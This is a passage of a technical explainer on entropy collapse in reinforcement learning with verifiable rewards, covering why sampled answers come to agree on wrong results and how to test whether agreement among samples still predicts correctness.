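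Jin and colleagues explain the result by saying that training samples likely tokens more often, so rewards concentrate the distribution and penalties spread it out. But each rare token has a larger effect when sampled, which cancels the difference in frequency, so the result must depend on something beyond a single small update. Clipping is a good candidate because it mostly discards updates to rare tokens, and those updates raise entropy in correct responses and lower it in wrong ones. These runs also made four updates on each batch, so the later updates were applied to a policy that had already changed.

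Positive-advantage tokens also differ in how they affect entropy, since rewarding a rare token raises it. In one run, Jin and colleagues discarded the updates for a small random share of these tokens, and final entropy was 0.058 nats. In another, they discarded the same share but chose from tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage, and final entropy was 0.209 nats. The covariance may predict step-to-step changes in entropy poorly, but it helps identify tokens whose updates lower entropy.

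Several papers from 2026 describe the collapse as the net effect of updates that lower entropy and updates that raise it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimated how much each token's update changed entropy and added up the estimates. The sum was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to almost zero. After that, the sum approached zero. The negative sum is close to a restatement of the fall in entropy, since entropy falls only when the lowering updates outweigh the raising ones, but the estimates for individual tokens can be used to find out which updates lower it.

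Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that a small fraction of tokens accounts for a large share of the total effect on entropy. The updates that raise entropy tend to fall on connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", where a sentence could continue in many ways. The updates that lower it tend to fall on words such as "find", "values" and "final". When they trained on only the entropy-raising updates, entropy held up but the model learned less. When they trained on only the entropy-lowering updates, reward improved early but entropy fell fast. Many of the updates that lower entropy therefore also teach the model to solve problems, so a developer can't just delete them.

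These accounts differ mostly in wording. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) calls likely tokens "peaks" and unlikely ones "valleys", and arrives at the same four directions of entropy change as the table above. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running Cui and colleagues' method in a common training library, had already stated that likely tokens with a high advantage reduce entropy and unlikely ones with a high advantage increase it.

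Explanations differ in substance on why entropy-lowering updates outweigh entropy-raising ones. *STARE* (2026), like Jin and colleagues, explains this by frequency. The model samples likely tokens more often, so most tokens in rewarded responses lower entropy. This is true, but frequency alone does not explain the fall, because each token in the minority has a larger effect. Either the link between likelihood and reward or the combination of clipping and repeated updates must account for the rest.

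### Causes to check in a real run

Any run in which likely tokens earn more reward than unlikely ones will tend to lose entropy. How fast it loses entropy depends on choices a developer can inspect, such as the clipping range. The evidence suggests that entropy also falls faster with repeated updates on the same batch, a narrow set of training questions, and too much supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

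**Repeated updates on the same batch.** In Jin and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy fell faster with more updates per round of rollouts. Llama's final entropy was 0.136 nats with one update per round, 0.050 with two and 0.038 with four. Its average accuracy in mathematics was 26.0% with one update and 21.4% with four, although reward on the training questions went up. Extra updates seem to amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way, because they also made entropy rise faster when Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit far enough for it to rise.

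Part of this is that more updates move the policy further. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the training of an open family of reasoning models, partly separates the two explanations. With two or four updates per round, entropy reached very low values within a few rounds, whether the extra updates came from splitting the batch or from reusing it. With one update per round, entropy declined gradually, and the main run went on for 2,700 steps. Runs with equally small batches but one update per round did not collapse early, so the smaller batches were not the cause. Quadrupling the number of questions in each round did not help while the number of updates stayed at four.

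However, making only one update per round does not always prevent entropy collapse. Xu and colleagues compared one update with eight on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and entropy fell from 0.25 nats to nearly zero along almost the same curve in both runs. Their one-update runs used a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. They also started from a different kind of model than the Skywork experiments, which used one that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. When entropy falls quickly, reducing the number of updates is worth trying first, provided that the learning rate stays the same.

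**Low diversity of training questions.** Jin and colleagues trained the same model on their full set of 17,000 mathematics questions and on smaller subsets, chosen either at random or from a few clusters of similar questions. Final entropy was 0.118 nats with the full set, about 0.09 with 1,246 questions and below 0.03 with 616. Clustered subsets ended with lower entropy than random subsets of the same size in four of five comparisons, but by at most 0.017 nats, which could be chance. The evidence that training on fewer questions lowers entropy is therefore clearer than the evidence that training on similar questions does.

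Accuracy does not always reveal this loss. The model trained on 616 clustered questions averaged 45.1% on the mathematics tests, slightly more than the 44.1% for the model trained on the full set, but its pass@64 was lower, at 69.6% against 74.4%.

The choice of questions may matter in other ways too. In the Skywork experiments, swapping one mathematics dataset for another, with the entropy bonus and all other settings unchanged, turned a steady decline in entropy into a steady rise. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* does not identify which property of the data was responsible. When each round had a single update, entropy followed much the same course with 16 to 64 questions per round and with 4 to 16 rollouts per question. Sampling temperature mattered more. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and the report recommends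 1.0.

**Too much supervised fine-tuning beforehand can lower entropy.** Developers often train a model on worked solutions, then start RLVR from whichever checkpoint scores best. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 problems, saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each with GRPO for 400 steps, using three random seeds. More fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy before RLVR from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats.

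GRPO then widened the relative gap in entropy. The least fine-tuned checkpoint had 4.3 times the entropy of the most fine-tuned one at step 10 and 12.3 times at step 400. Over those steps, entropy fell by 37% in the least fine-tuned checkpoint and by 78% in the most fine-tuned one. The most fine-tuned checkpoint had looked best before GRPO but did worst, with a best pass@10 during training of 48.1%, compared with 80.6% for the least fine-tuned.

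The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Aphale and Liu tracked entropy during GRPO using only the first token of the response on five problems, and took the lowest of the five values. On 40 problems before GRPO, the average entropies differed by a factor of only 1.9. The gap in pass@10 was also much smaller in their more thorough evaluation after training, which used 128 samples per problem and gave the two checkpoints scores of 59.7% and 55.3%. Higher starting entropy also did not always go with a higher peak, since the checkpoint with 3.8 passes had slightly more entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9 but peaked lower.

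Aphale and Liu argue that a model with little variety produces groups of rollouts that all get the same reward, and that it learns nothing from them. With eight rollouts per question, more than half the groups have identical rewards once the success rate drops below 8.3%. In one seed, the most fine-tuned checkpoint's success rate was down to 2% by step 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups would be entirely wrong. This accounts well for the failure to learn but less well for the continued fall in entropy, since a group that produces no update shouldn't lower entropy either. Aphale and Liu therefore also appeal to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

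They repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where fine-tuning cut the starting entropy by more than half, from 0.399 to 0.185 nats. This time, pass@10 peaked between 86% and 89% for every checkpoint. Before RLVR, these models solved 35% to 41% of problems on a single attempt, far above the level at which most groups become uniform. A developer choosing a checkpoint should therefore measure its success rate at the rollout temperature as well as its entropy, because low entropy was most harmful when the model also rarely succeeded.

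## How samples come to agree on a wrong answer

Verifiable-reward training never rewards a wrong answer, so it is puzzling that a model could come to repeat one in every sample. The average update on a question even pushes against its wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves this for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each possible answer, showing that the expected update moves the logits in the direction that raises the probability of a right answer fastest. The proof covers two relatives of GRPO, one of which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, that division changes the size of the average update but not its direction, so GRPO pushes the same way.

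Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question, B, with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.35 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes these probabilities to 0.38, 0.43 and 0.18, which makes the right answer the most likely. If training on a question makes its wrong answers less likely, then something the simplified policy leaves out must cause samples to agree on a wrong answer. Real networks share parameters across questions, so training on one question changes the answers to others. Groups of rollouts are also small in practice, and some contain no right answer.

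### Sharpening that carries over to other questions

A policy gets sharper when its likely answers gain probability at the expense of the rest. A simple way to imitate this is to raise every answer's probability to some power, then divide by the total so they sum to one. For a single-token answer, a power of 4 is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.25. Suppose question A has a right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and question B is as above. The table shows the probability of the top answer to each question and the chance that ten samples all agree.

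| Power | Top answer to A (right) | Top answer to B (wrong) | Ten samples agree on A | Ten samples agree on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 24% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.99996 | 0.993 | over 99.9% | 94% |

Moderate sharpening makes agreement more useful here, because it widens the gap between the two questions from 0.05 to 0.15. At a power of 20, the right answer still has the higher probability, but ten samples rarely show the difference. If we count ties as half, they rank A above B with probability 0.53, close to guessing. With 500 samples, B would show at least one dissenting answer 96% of the time and A only 2% of the time. The policy still holds the information, but recovering it takes fifty times as many samples.

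Sharpening can also change how questions rank by confidence, although the order of answers within each question stays the same at any power. A right answer with probability 0.5, whose closest alternative has 0.45, rises only to 0.60 at a power of 4. A wrong answer with probability 0.45, whose alternatives have 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15, rises to 0.92. Sharpening favours answers with no close alternative, whether or not they are right.

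This arithmetic only illustrates how a reward for right answers could favour sharpening in general. RLVR doesn't raise answer probabilities to a power, and on question B the checked reward works against the wrong answer. But suppose that training could only sharpen the answer distributions for all questions together, and that nine questions in ten were like A and one like B. Average accuracy would rise from 48.5% at a power of 1 to a peak of 90.3% at a power of 12, where B's wrong answer has a probability of 0.95. The reward would favour sharpening because the gain on questions like A outweighs the loss on questions like B. A real network can also learn something specific to B, so the result depends on how much an update from one question changes the answers to others.

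Most of the change in a model's output on a question comes from training on other questions, according to Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, the other questions therefore have a much larger combined effect. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output on each model that Wilson and colleagues measured. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) describes a similar coupling between tokens in GRPO with checked answers. Whether a token's probability rises or falls can depend on other tokens in the batch as well as on its own advantage. The coupling between two tokens is strongest when the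 model is unsure about both, so training on other questions probably has the most effect on questions where the model is undecided.

These results establish that updates carry over to other problems, but they don't establish that the effect is sharpening. The best evidence for sharpening comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded the model's own confidence instead of checking its answers. On all six problems, the rollout with the highest reward was mostly wrong. But on two problems outside the training set, the model's most probable response changed from wrong to right. He and colleagues explain this as sharpening that spread to problems where the model's confidence already favoured the right answer.

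The rest of the explanation is inference. If sharpening also spreads under checked rewards, it should make wrong answers more common on unseen questions where the model already favours them. This is plausible because entropy falls when likely tokens earn more reward than unlikely ones, and a network can learn to follow its most likely continuation in general. It would also fit the steep fall in DAPO-32B's answer entropy on the Minerva problems, most of which it continued to get wrong. A rival explanation is that a better-trained model makes fewer random errors, so samples that used to scatter now give whatever answer its usual method produces, even if that method is wrong for the question.

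Shared updates also spread correct reasoning, which works against unanimous errors. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions in a training batch where most of the model's answers were wrong. For each question, they measured the cosine between the batch update and the direction that would most improve the model's answers to that question (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). With correct labels, the other questions in the batch contributed +0.074 to this cosine on average, so the shared update mostly pushed the model towards the right answers on these questions. Unanimous errors would have to arise on questions where this effect is missing or too weak.

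### Groups without a right answer

When all of a question's rollouts are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training on that question doesn't correct the model's answers. This is true whether 16 rollouts give 16 different wrong answers or the same one 16 times. The group therefore neither creates agreement nor breaks it up.

Groups with no right answer become common as the right answer gets rarer. On question B, the model starts with a 35% chance of being right, and all 16 rollouts are wrong only 0.1% of the time. After sharpening at a power of 20, its chance of being right is 0.65%, and 90% of groups contain no right answer. A single right rollout among 16 produces a strong correction, with an advantage of +3.87 for that rollout and −0.26 for each wrong one. But the model would get a correction on only one visit to the question in ten, and updates from other questions keep changing its answers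 in the meantime.

Many groups give no update even at the start of training. When Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Qwen3-4B-Base to each of 256 questions, only 164 questions had both right and wrong responses. For the other 36%, the responses were all right or all wrong, so they had zero advantage under correct labels.

*DAPO* replaces zero-advantage groups by sampling more questions until the batch is full. This is meant to make training more efficient, because such groups shrink the batch's gradient and make it noisier. Adding this step raised the system's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Dropping an all-wrong group loses no correction from the checked reward, because the reward gave none, but it can lose the effect of other terms in the objective. For example, a KL penalty, which *DAPO* does not use, would still act on a zero-advantage group and pull the policy back towards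 the reference model, which may have given more varied answers.

It is only an inference that carried-over sharpening pushes questions to the point where every rollout is wrong and leaves them there.

### Overconfidence from dividing by the standard deviation

A training algorithm can also make a model overconfident when the reward favours accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict events that are partly chance. The model stated the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this reward, stating the true probability gives the highest average reward over many events.

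In the first experiment, a minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for questions in 20 categories with known rates. After training with GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on cells, and laboratory results served as the correct answers. The table compares GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

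| Training | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation were also well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Changing the clipping range, or making ten updates per round instead of one, made almost no difference in the simulation.

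For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half of the rollouts state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9. If the event happens, the reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher than the reward for 0.7. If it doesn't, the reward for 0.9 is 1.10 lower. On average it is 0.15 lower, as it should be. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of 0.9 becomes +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the size of the original difference. Since the event happens 70% of the time, the average advantage of 0.9 is +0.4, and GRPO reinforces the overconfident prediction. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias grows as the predictions become more extreme, so the process is self-reinforcing.

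The result concerns the probabilities a model states, not agreement among its samples. The mechanism also doesn't transfer directly to math problems with a fixed answer and a reward of 0 or 1, because there the division doesn't change the average direction of the update. Removing the division is a proven remedy for stated probabilities, but it may not affect agreement.

However, a plain 0/1 reward is enough to produce unanimous answers about chance outcomes. If an event happens 70% of the time, a model that always answers "yes" gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that answers "yes" in 70% of its samples gets 0.58. The policy with the highest average reward has an agreement of 1.0 and is wrong 30% of the time. The same calculation applies to any set of questions that the model can't tell apart, as long as one answer is right for most of them.

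### Rewards for agreement itself

Some training methods reward agreement directly. They use no answer key, so developers can apply them to questions without known answers. In the most common version, the model samples several responses to a question, and every response that gives the most frequent answer earns a reward of 1. The reward therefore favours a wrong answer when that answer is the most frequent. Comparing the results with those from training that checks answers against a key helps to separate the effects of the reward from those of shared updates.

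For a question with two possible answers, let $p$ be the probability of the right one. The checked reward pushes the log-odds of the right answer up by an average of $p(1-p)$ per step, apart from the learning rate. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average push of a majority-vote reward with three samples:

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive when the right answer leads and negative when it trails. At $p = 0.4$, the push is +0.24 under the checked reward and −0.048 under the vote. Both pushes approach zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so once nearly all samples give the same answer, neither reward changes $p$ much.

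Zhang, Yao et al. (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, proved that under a majority-vote reward the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. He et al. proved that the convergence is geometric if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. *PowerFlow* (2026) derives the same limit using the average reward, which ignores the randomness of real samples.

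That randomness matters when two answers start close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that a few early groups of samples can give the lead to the answer that started second, which won 30% of the runs in one simulation. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 0.95. Among 1,792 decided questions in the sets trained for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner. The winner was often wrong on hard questions.

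Accuracy can still improve for a while. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes and found that this matched or beat training on correct labels at first. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the KL penalty, and performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

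Rewards for the model's own certainty fail in other ways. A reward for the total probability of a response favours short responses, because every added token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy can lead the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for certainty. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it first preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

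The worst failures involve many questions at once. Ding notes that He and colleagues found training stable with 128 questions or fewer, but not with 512 or more, and attributes this to shared parameters. Every question's reward reinforces anything in the network that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number, while parameters specific to one question are reinforced only by that question's reward. In a small Transformer, removing a direction shared across questions prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward because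 all its rollouts agreed.

Majority votes track correct labels surprisingly well, given that they reinforce wrong majorities. On five models, the expected update from majority votes had a cosine of about 1 with the update from correct labels. Wilson and colleagues explain that right answers to different questions have something in common, so their gradients point partly the same way, while the gradients from wrong majorities point in different directions and mostly cancel across a batch. A wrong label also has very little effect on the model's answers to its own question, because almost all of the change in those answers comes from training on the other questions. Sharpening can spread between questions for the same reason.

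They tested this account by corrupting correct labels on purpose. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the direction of the expected update intact. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which chose the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct one to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the similarity was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Errors that recur across questions, as a widespread misconception would, are therefore much more harmful than frequent but unrelated ones.

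The cancellation is also incomplete over a whole run. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer among 64 samples was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems when the model was trained on correct labels and 77.2% when it was trained on majority votes, up from 74.7% before training. The difference is far larger on a small set of hard questions. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, which it had solved 7.5% of the time before training. Correct labels raised this to 62.7% and majority votes to 22.1%. Agreement among samples rose much faster with votes and soon reached its maximum, so the model had probably become nearly unanimous on many problems that it got wrong. Most majority answers were wrong at the start, and the model saw the same few problems repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate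 under these conditions.

In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the average vote reward in a group of samples equals the group's agreement. Agreement on the training questions rose almost as fast when the model was trained on correct labels as when it was trained on votes. Agreement can exceed accuracy only on questions where the majority is wrong, since the two are equal on the rest. The gap between them grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with votes but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with correct labels, so the samples trained on correct labels agreed more without putting more net weight on wrong majorities. This is evidence against the idea that checked rewards quickly produce unanimous errors, though it covers only 20 steps of one model on its own training questions, where the checker can still correct it. Under the sharpening argument, unanimous errors should appear on unseen questions and late in training.

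## How to test whether agreement still predicts correctness

A developer can check whether unanimous errors appear on unseen questions late in training by comparing a checkpoint from before RLVR with one from the end. The test requires only repeated samples and an answer key.

### Running the comparison

1. Choose several hundred held-out questions with known answers, including a set from outside the training subject.
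2. Sample both checkpoints with the same prompt, temperature, top-p, length limit and number of samples, and extract the answers with the same parser.
3. For each question, take the most common answer, mark it right or wrong, and record the agreement. Break tied votes at random.
4. For each checkpoint, compute accuracy, average agreement, AUROC, ECE, the accuracy when it answers only its most confident 50% or 80% of questions, and the share of questions with a unanimous error.
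5. To get error margins, redraw the questions at random with replacement a few thousand times, using the same draw for both checkpoints, and recompute the differences each time.

Both checkpoints need the same number of samples per question, because that number alone changes the AUROC. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. The AUROC of agreement in mathematics averaged 0.706 with two samples per question, 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. If one checkpoint has 32 saved samples per question and the other has 8, they can be compared fairly by repeatedly drawing 8 of the 32 and averaging the results.

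The developer should also decide in advance how to count responses with no readable answer. Suppose six of ten responses answer 42 and four hit the length limit. Agreement is 1.0 if we drop the unfinished responses and 0.6 if we count them in the total. Del and colleagues drop them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, counts them in the total but not toward any answer. That is safer here, because four failures in ten are a reason for doubt.

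A change in the share of readable answers can look like a change in agreement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, after checking that the two modes gave readable answers at rates within 2% of each other. A base model that has not learned the answer format may fail this check, in which case the developer needs a prompt that both checkpoints can follow.

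### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer asks a model 100 questions before and after training. The only signal is whether all the sampled answers to a question agree.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 |
| Unanimous and right | 50 | 78 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 6 | 16 |
| AUROC of unanimity | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Reliability of a unanimous answer | 89% | 83% |

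The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is unanimous and a randomly chosen wrong one is not, plus half the chance that they tie. Before training, the right answer is unanimous with probability 50/70, or 0.71, and the wrong one with probability 6/30, or 0.20. The chance that only the right one is unanimous is 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57, and the chance of a tie is 0.37, so the AUROC is 0.76. After training, the probabilities of unanimity are 0.975 and 0.80, so most pairs tie and the AUROC falls to 0.59.

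Accuracy rose by ten points, but disagreement between samples became a worse warning of error. Before training, 24 of the 30 wrong answers came with some disagreement, compared with only 4 of 20 afterwards.

Which checkpoint is better depends on how many questions it has to answer. If each answers only 56, the earlier checkpoint gets 89% of them right and the trained one 83%. If each has to answer 94, the earlier checkpoint must include many questions on which its samples disagreed, and its accuracy falls to 72%, while the trained one stays at 83%. They are equally accurate at about 65 questions. A developer could make either checkpoint look better by publishing accuracy for only one number of questions.

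### Results that can mislead

Ties at full agreement become more common as a policy loses entropy, and careless code handles them badly. On 50 GSM8K problems, Sethi found that counting ties correctly raised the AUROC of agreement among four samples from 0.870 to 0.919. Ties also affect accuracy at a fixed share of questions. In the worked example, the "most confident 50" after training are any 50 of the 94 unanimous answers, so accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 100%, depending on the order of the file. The remedy is to report the average over random orders. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the formula. If the answers ranked above the tied group number $t$ and include $a$ errors, and the tied group has $g$ answers with $b$ errors, then accepting $j$ of the tied answers gives an expected error rate of

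$$\frac{a + jb/g}{t + j}$$

Here $t$ and $a$ are zero, so the expected error rate is 16/94, or 17%.

ECE can improve simply because accuracy rose. If a policy gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and $q$ is above its accuracy, the ECE is $q$ minus the accuracy. The ECE of a fully collapsed policy therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, although agreement is as uninformative as before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in real comparisons between models, where larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (correlation −0.67). ECE is easier to interpret when unanimous answers have their own bin, because that bin adds exactly the share of questions with unanimous errors. In the worked example, its contribution rises from 0.06 to 0.16.

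A strong model may also give too few wrong answers to rank. Sethi scored 60 GSM8K answers, but only 4 were wrong and the samples disagreed on only 2 questions. The AUROC was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.0. If every answer is right, AUROC is undefined, and software that prints 1.0 is wrong. The worked example is fairly small too. If we treat the two checkpoints as independent, the 0.17 fall in AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.13, so it is probably real. The 6-point fall in reliability has a margin of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 questions in the same proportions, the margin for reliability would shrink to just under 6 points. Adding harder questions is often the easiest way to get more errors.

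Del and colleagues' results also show why testing only in mathematics is not enough. With eight samples, the AUROC of agreement averaged 0.794 in mathematics, 0.755 in other technical subjects and 0.713 in the humanities. They suggest that the results are stronger in mathematics because RLVR mostly uses mathematics problems. But some of their mathematics tasks had free-form answers, whereas the humanities tasks were mostly multiple choice, and they did not test the models before RLVR. It is more useful to compare the AUROC before and after RLVR within each subject.

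Multiple-choice questions need particular care because they have few wrong options, so wrong answers often agree by chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this chance agreement by assuming that a model is right with probability $p$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other $C-1$ options, so each wrong option gets $(1-p)/(C-1)$. At 40% accuracy that is 20% on a four-option question but 0.06% on an AIME problem, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The estimate has to use each question's own difficulty. With one average accuracy for all questions, it predicted wrong majorities on at most 0.6% of questions in three of four tests, while the real share in those tests was 42% or more. Even with each question's own difficulty, evenly spread errors accounted for only 34% to 55% of the agreement behind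 wrong majorities in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, leaving 45% to 66% that chance did not explain.

Lucky guesses also limit how high AUROC can go, since a right guess looks just like a wrong one. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ either knows the answer or guesses evenly, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Althoubi shows that it knows a fraction $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and that its AUROC cannot exceed

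$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

With four options, this ceiling is 0.83 at 50% accuracy and 0.93 at 70%. RLVR could therefore raise the AUROC on a multiple-choice test just by reducing guessing. Ding (2026) also found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that part of the agreement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came from the position of the options. Free-form questions avoid both problems, so they are the better choice for the main test.

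### Separating sharpening from other changes

Training may have done little more than lowering the temperature would. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that sampling a sharpened policy at a temperature of 0.8 resembles sampling the original policy at some lower temperature. To control for this, the developer can sample the earlier checkpoint at several temperatures, such as 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and find the one at which its average agreement matches the trained checkpoint's at the usual temperature. The developer can then compare the two checkpoints' AUROC and unanimous errors at equal agreement.

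Suppose that in the worked example a low temperature makes the earlier checkpoint unanimous on 94 questions too, with 68 right and 26 wrong. Its AUROC drops to 0.55. The trained checkpoint's 0.59 is no worse, so sharpening alone could explain why training lowered the AUROC. If the earlier checkpoint had kept an AUROC of 0.70 at the same level of agreement, training would have done something more harmful than sharpening, such as moving probability towards particular wrong answers.

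Developers can also raise the trained model's temperature until its output entropy roughly matches the base model's, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did. On the AMC 2023 problems, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's accuracy stayed fairly stable across temperatures, while the base model's dropped above 1.0. Raising the trained model's temperature also tests a possible remedy, because a developer can use the higher setting in the finished product if it restores the AUROC without lowering accuracy much.

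Neither adjustment is exact. Temperature acts on every token, so over a long solution it can change which answer is most common. Two checkpoints with the same average agreement can also differ in agreement on individual questions. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is a useful cross-check. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so if the two checkpoints give different greedy answers, training has done more than rescale the probabilities.

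### Comparing at equal accuracy and difficulty

Yang and colleagues correct for accuracy by reweighting the answers. In the worked example, giving each right answer a weight of 70/80 and each wrong one a weight of 30/20 brings the trained checkpoint down to 70% accuracy. The reliability of a unanimous answer is then 74%, compared with 89% before training. Without reweighting, the fall looks less than half as large because training also raised accuracy. Reweighting leaves the AUROC at 0.59, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

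AUROC can still change because training fixes some errors and not others. Suppose training corrects 14 of the 24 wrong answers that came with disagreement, makes the corrected answers unanimous and changes nothing else. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.69, although no answer has got worse. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that comparing AUROC is fair only when the underlying model is the same. In response, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) argues that confidence would in practice change along with the answers, and reports almost no correlation between AUROC and accuracy (0.03) across 523 image classifiers. That is good evidence that AUROC has no general bias towards weak models, but it doesn't rule out the problem for two checkpoints of one model, where training may fix the easy errors first.

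Counting unanimous errors helps to test whether agreement still predicts correctness. In the worked example, the count rose from 6 to 16, an increase that correcting other questions could not have caused. But the count is an imperfect test because a more accurate model has fewer errors that could be unanimous. Althoubi withdrew a similar measure for this reason.

A better control uses only questions that both checkpoints get wrong. For these, Althoubi measures how often two wrong samples give the same answer. If a question has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give answer $a$, the chance is

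$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

One measure is the share of pairs of wrong samples that give the same answer. If eight wrong samples split 6 and 2 between two answers, the share is 0.57. Correct samples don't enter the calculation, so a gain in accuracy cannot raise the figure directly. The measure requires at least two wrong samples per question, which reduces the number of usable questions. When Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with reasoning on and off, 25 problems qualified with it on and 117 with it off, but only 21 qualified in both modes.

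Another option is to group the questions by how often the earlier checkpoint gets them right, then compare the checkpoints within each group. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) did this with 256 responses per question and found that answer entropy fell even on questions the base model almost never got right. The samples used for grouping should be separate from those used for the comparison. Otherwise, some questions will end up in the hardest group only because the earlier checkpoint was unlucky, and the later checkpoint will seem to improve on them even if it hasn't.

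### How many samples to draw

If the policy gives its top answer with probability $p$, it takes an average of $1/(1-p)$ samples to see a different answer. Drawing that many samples gives roughly a 63% to 67% chance of seeing a different answer, and a 95% chance takes about three times as many.

| Probability of the top answer | $1/(1-p)$ | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing another answer |
|---|---|---|
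| 0.80 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 |

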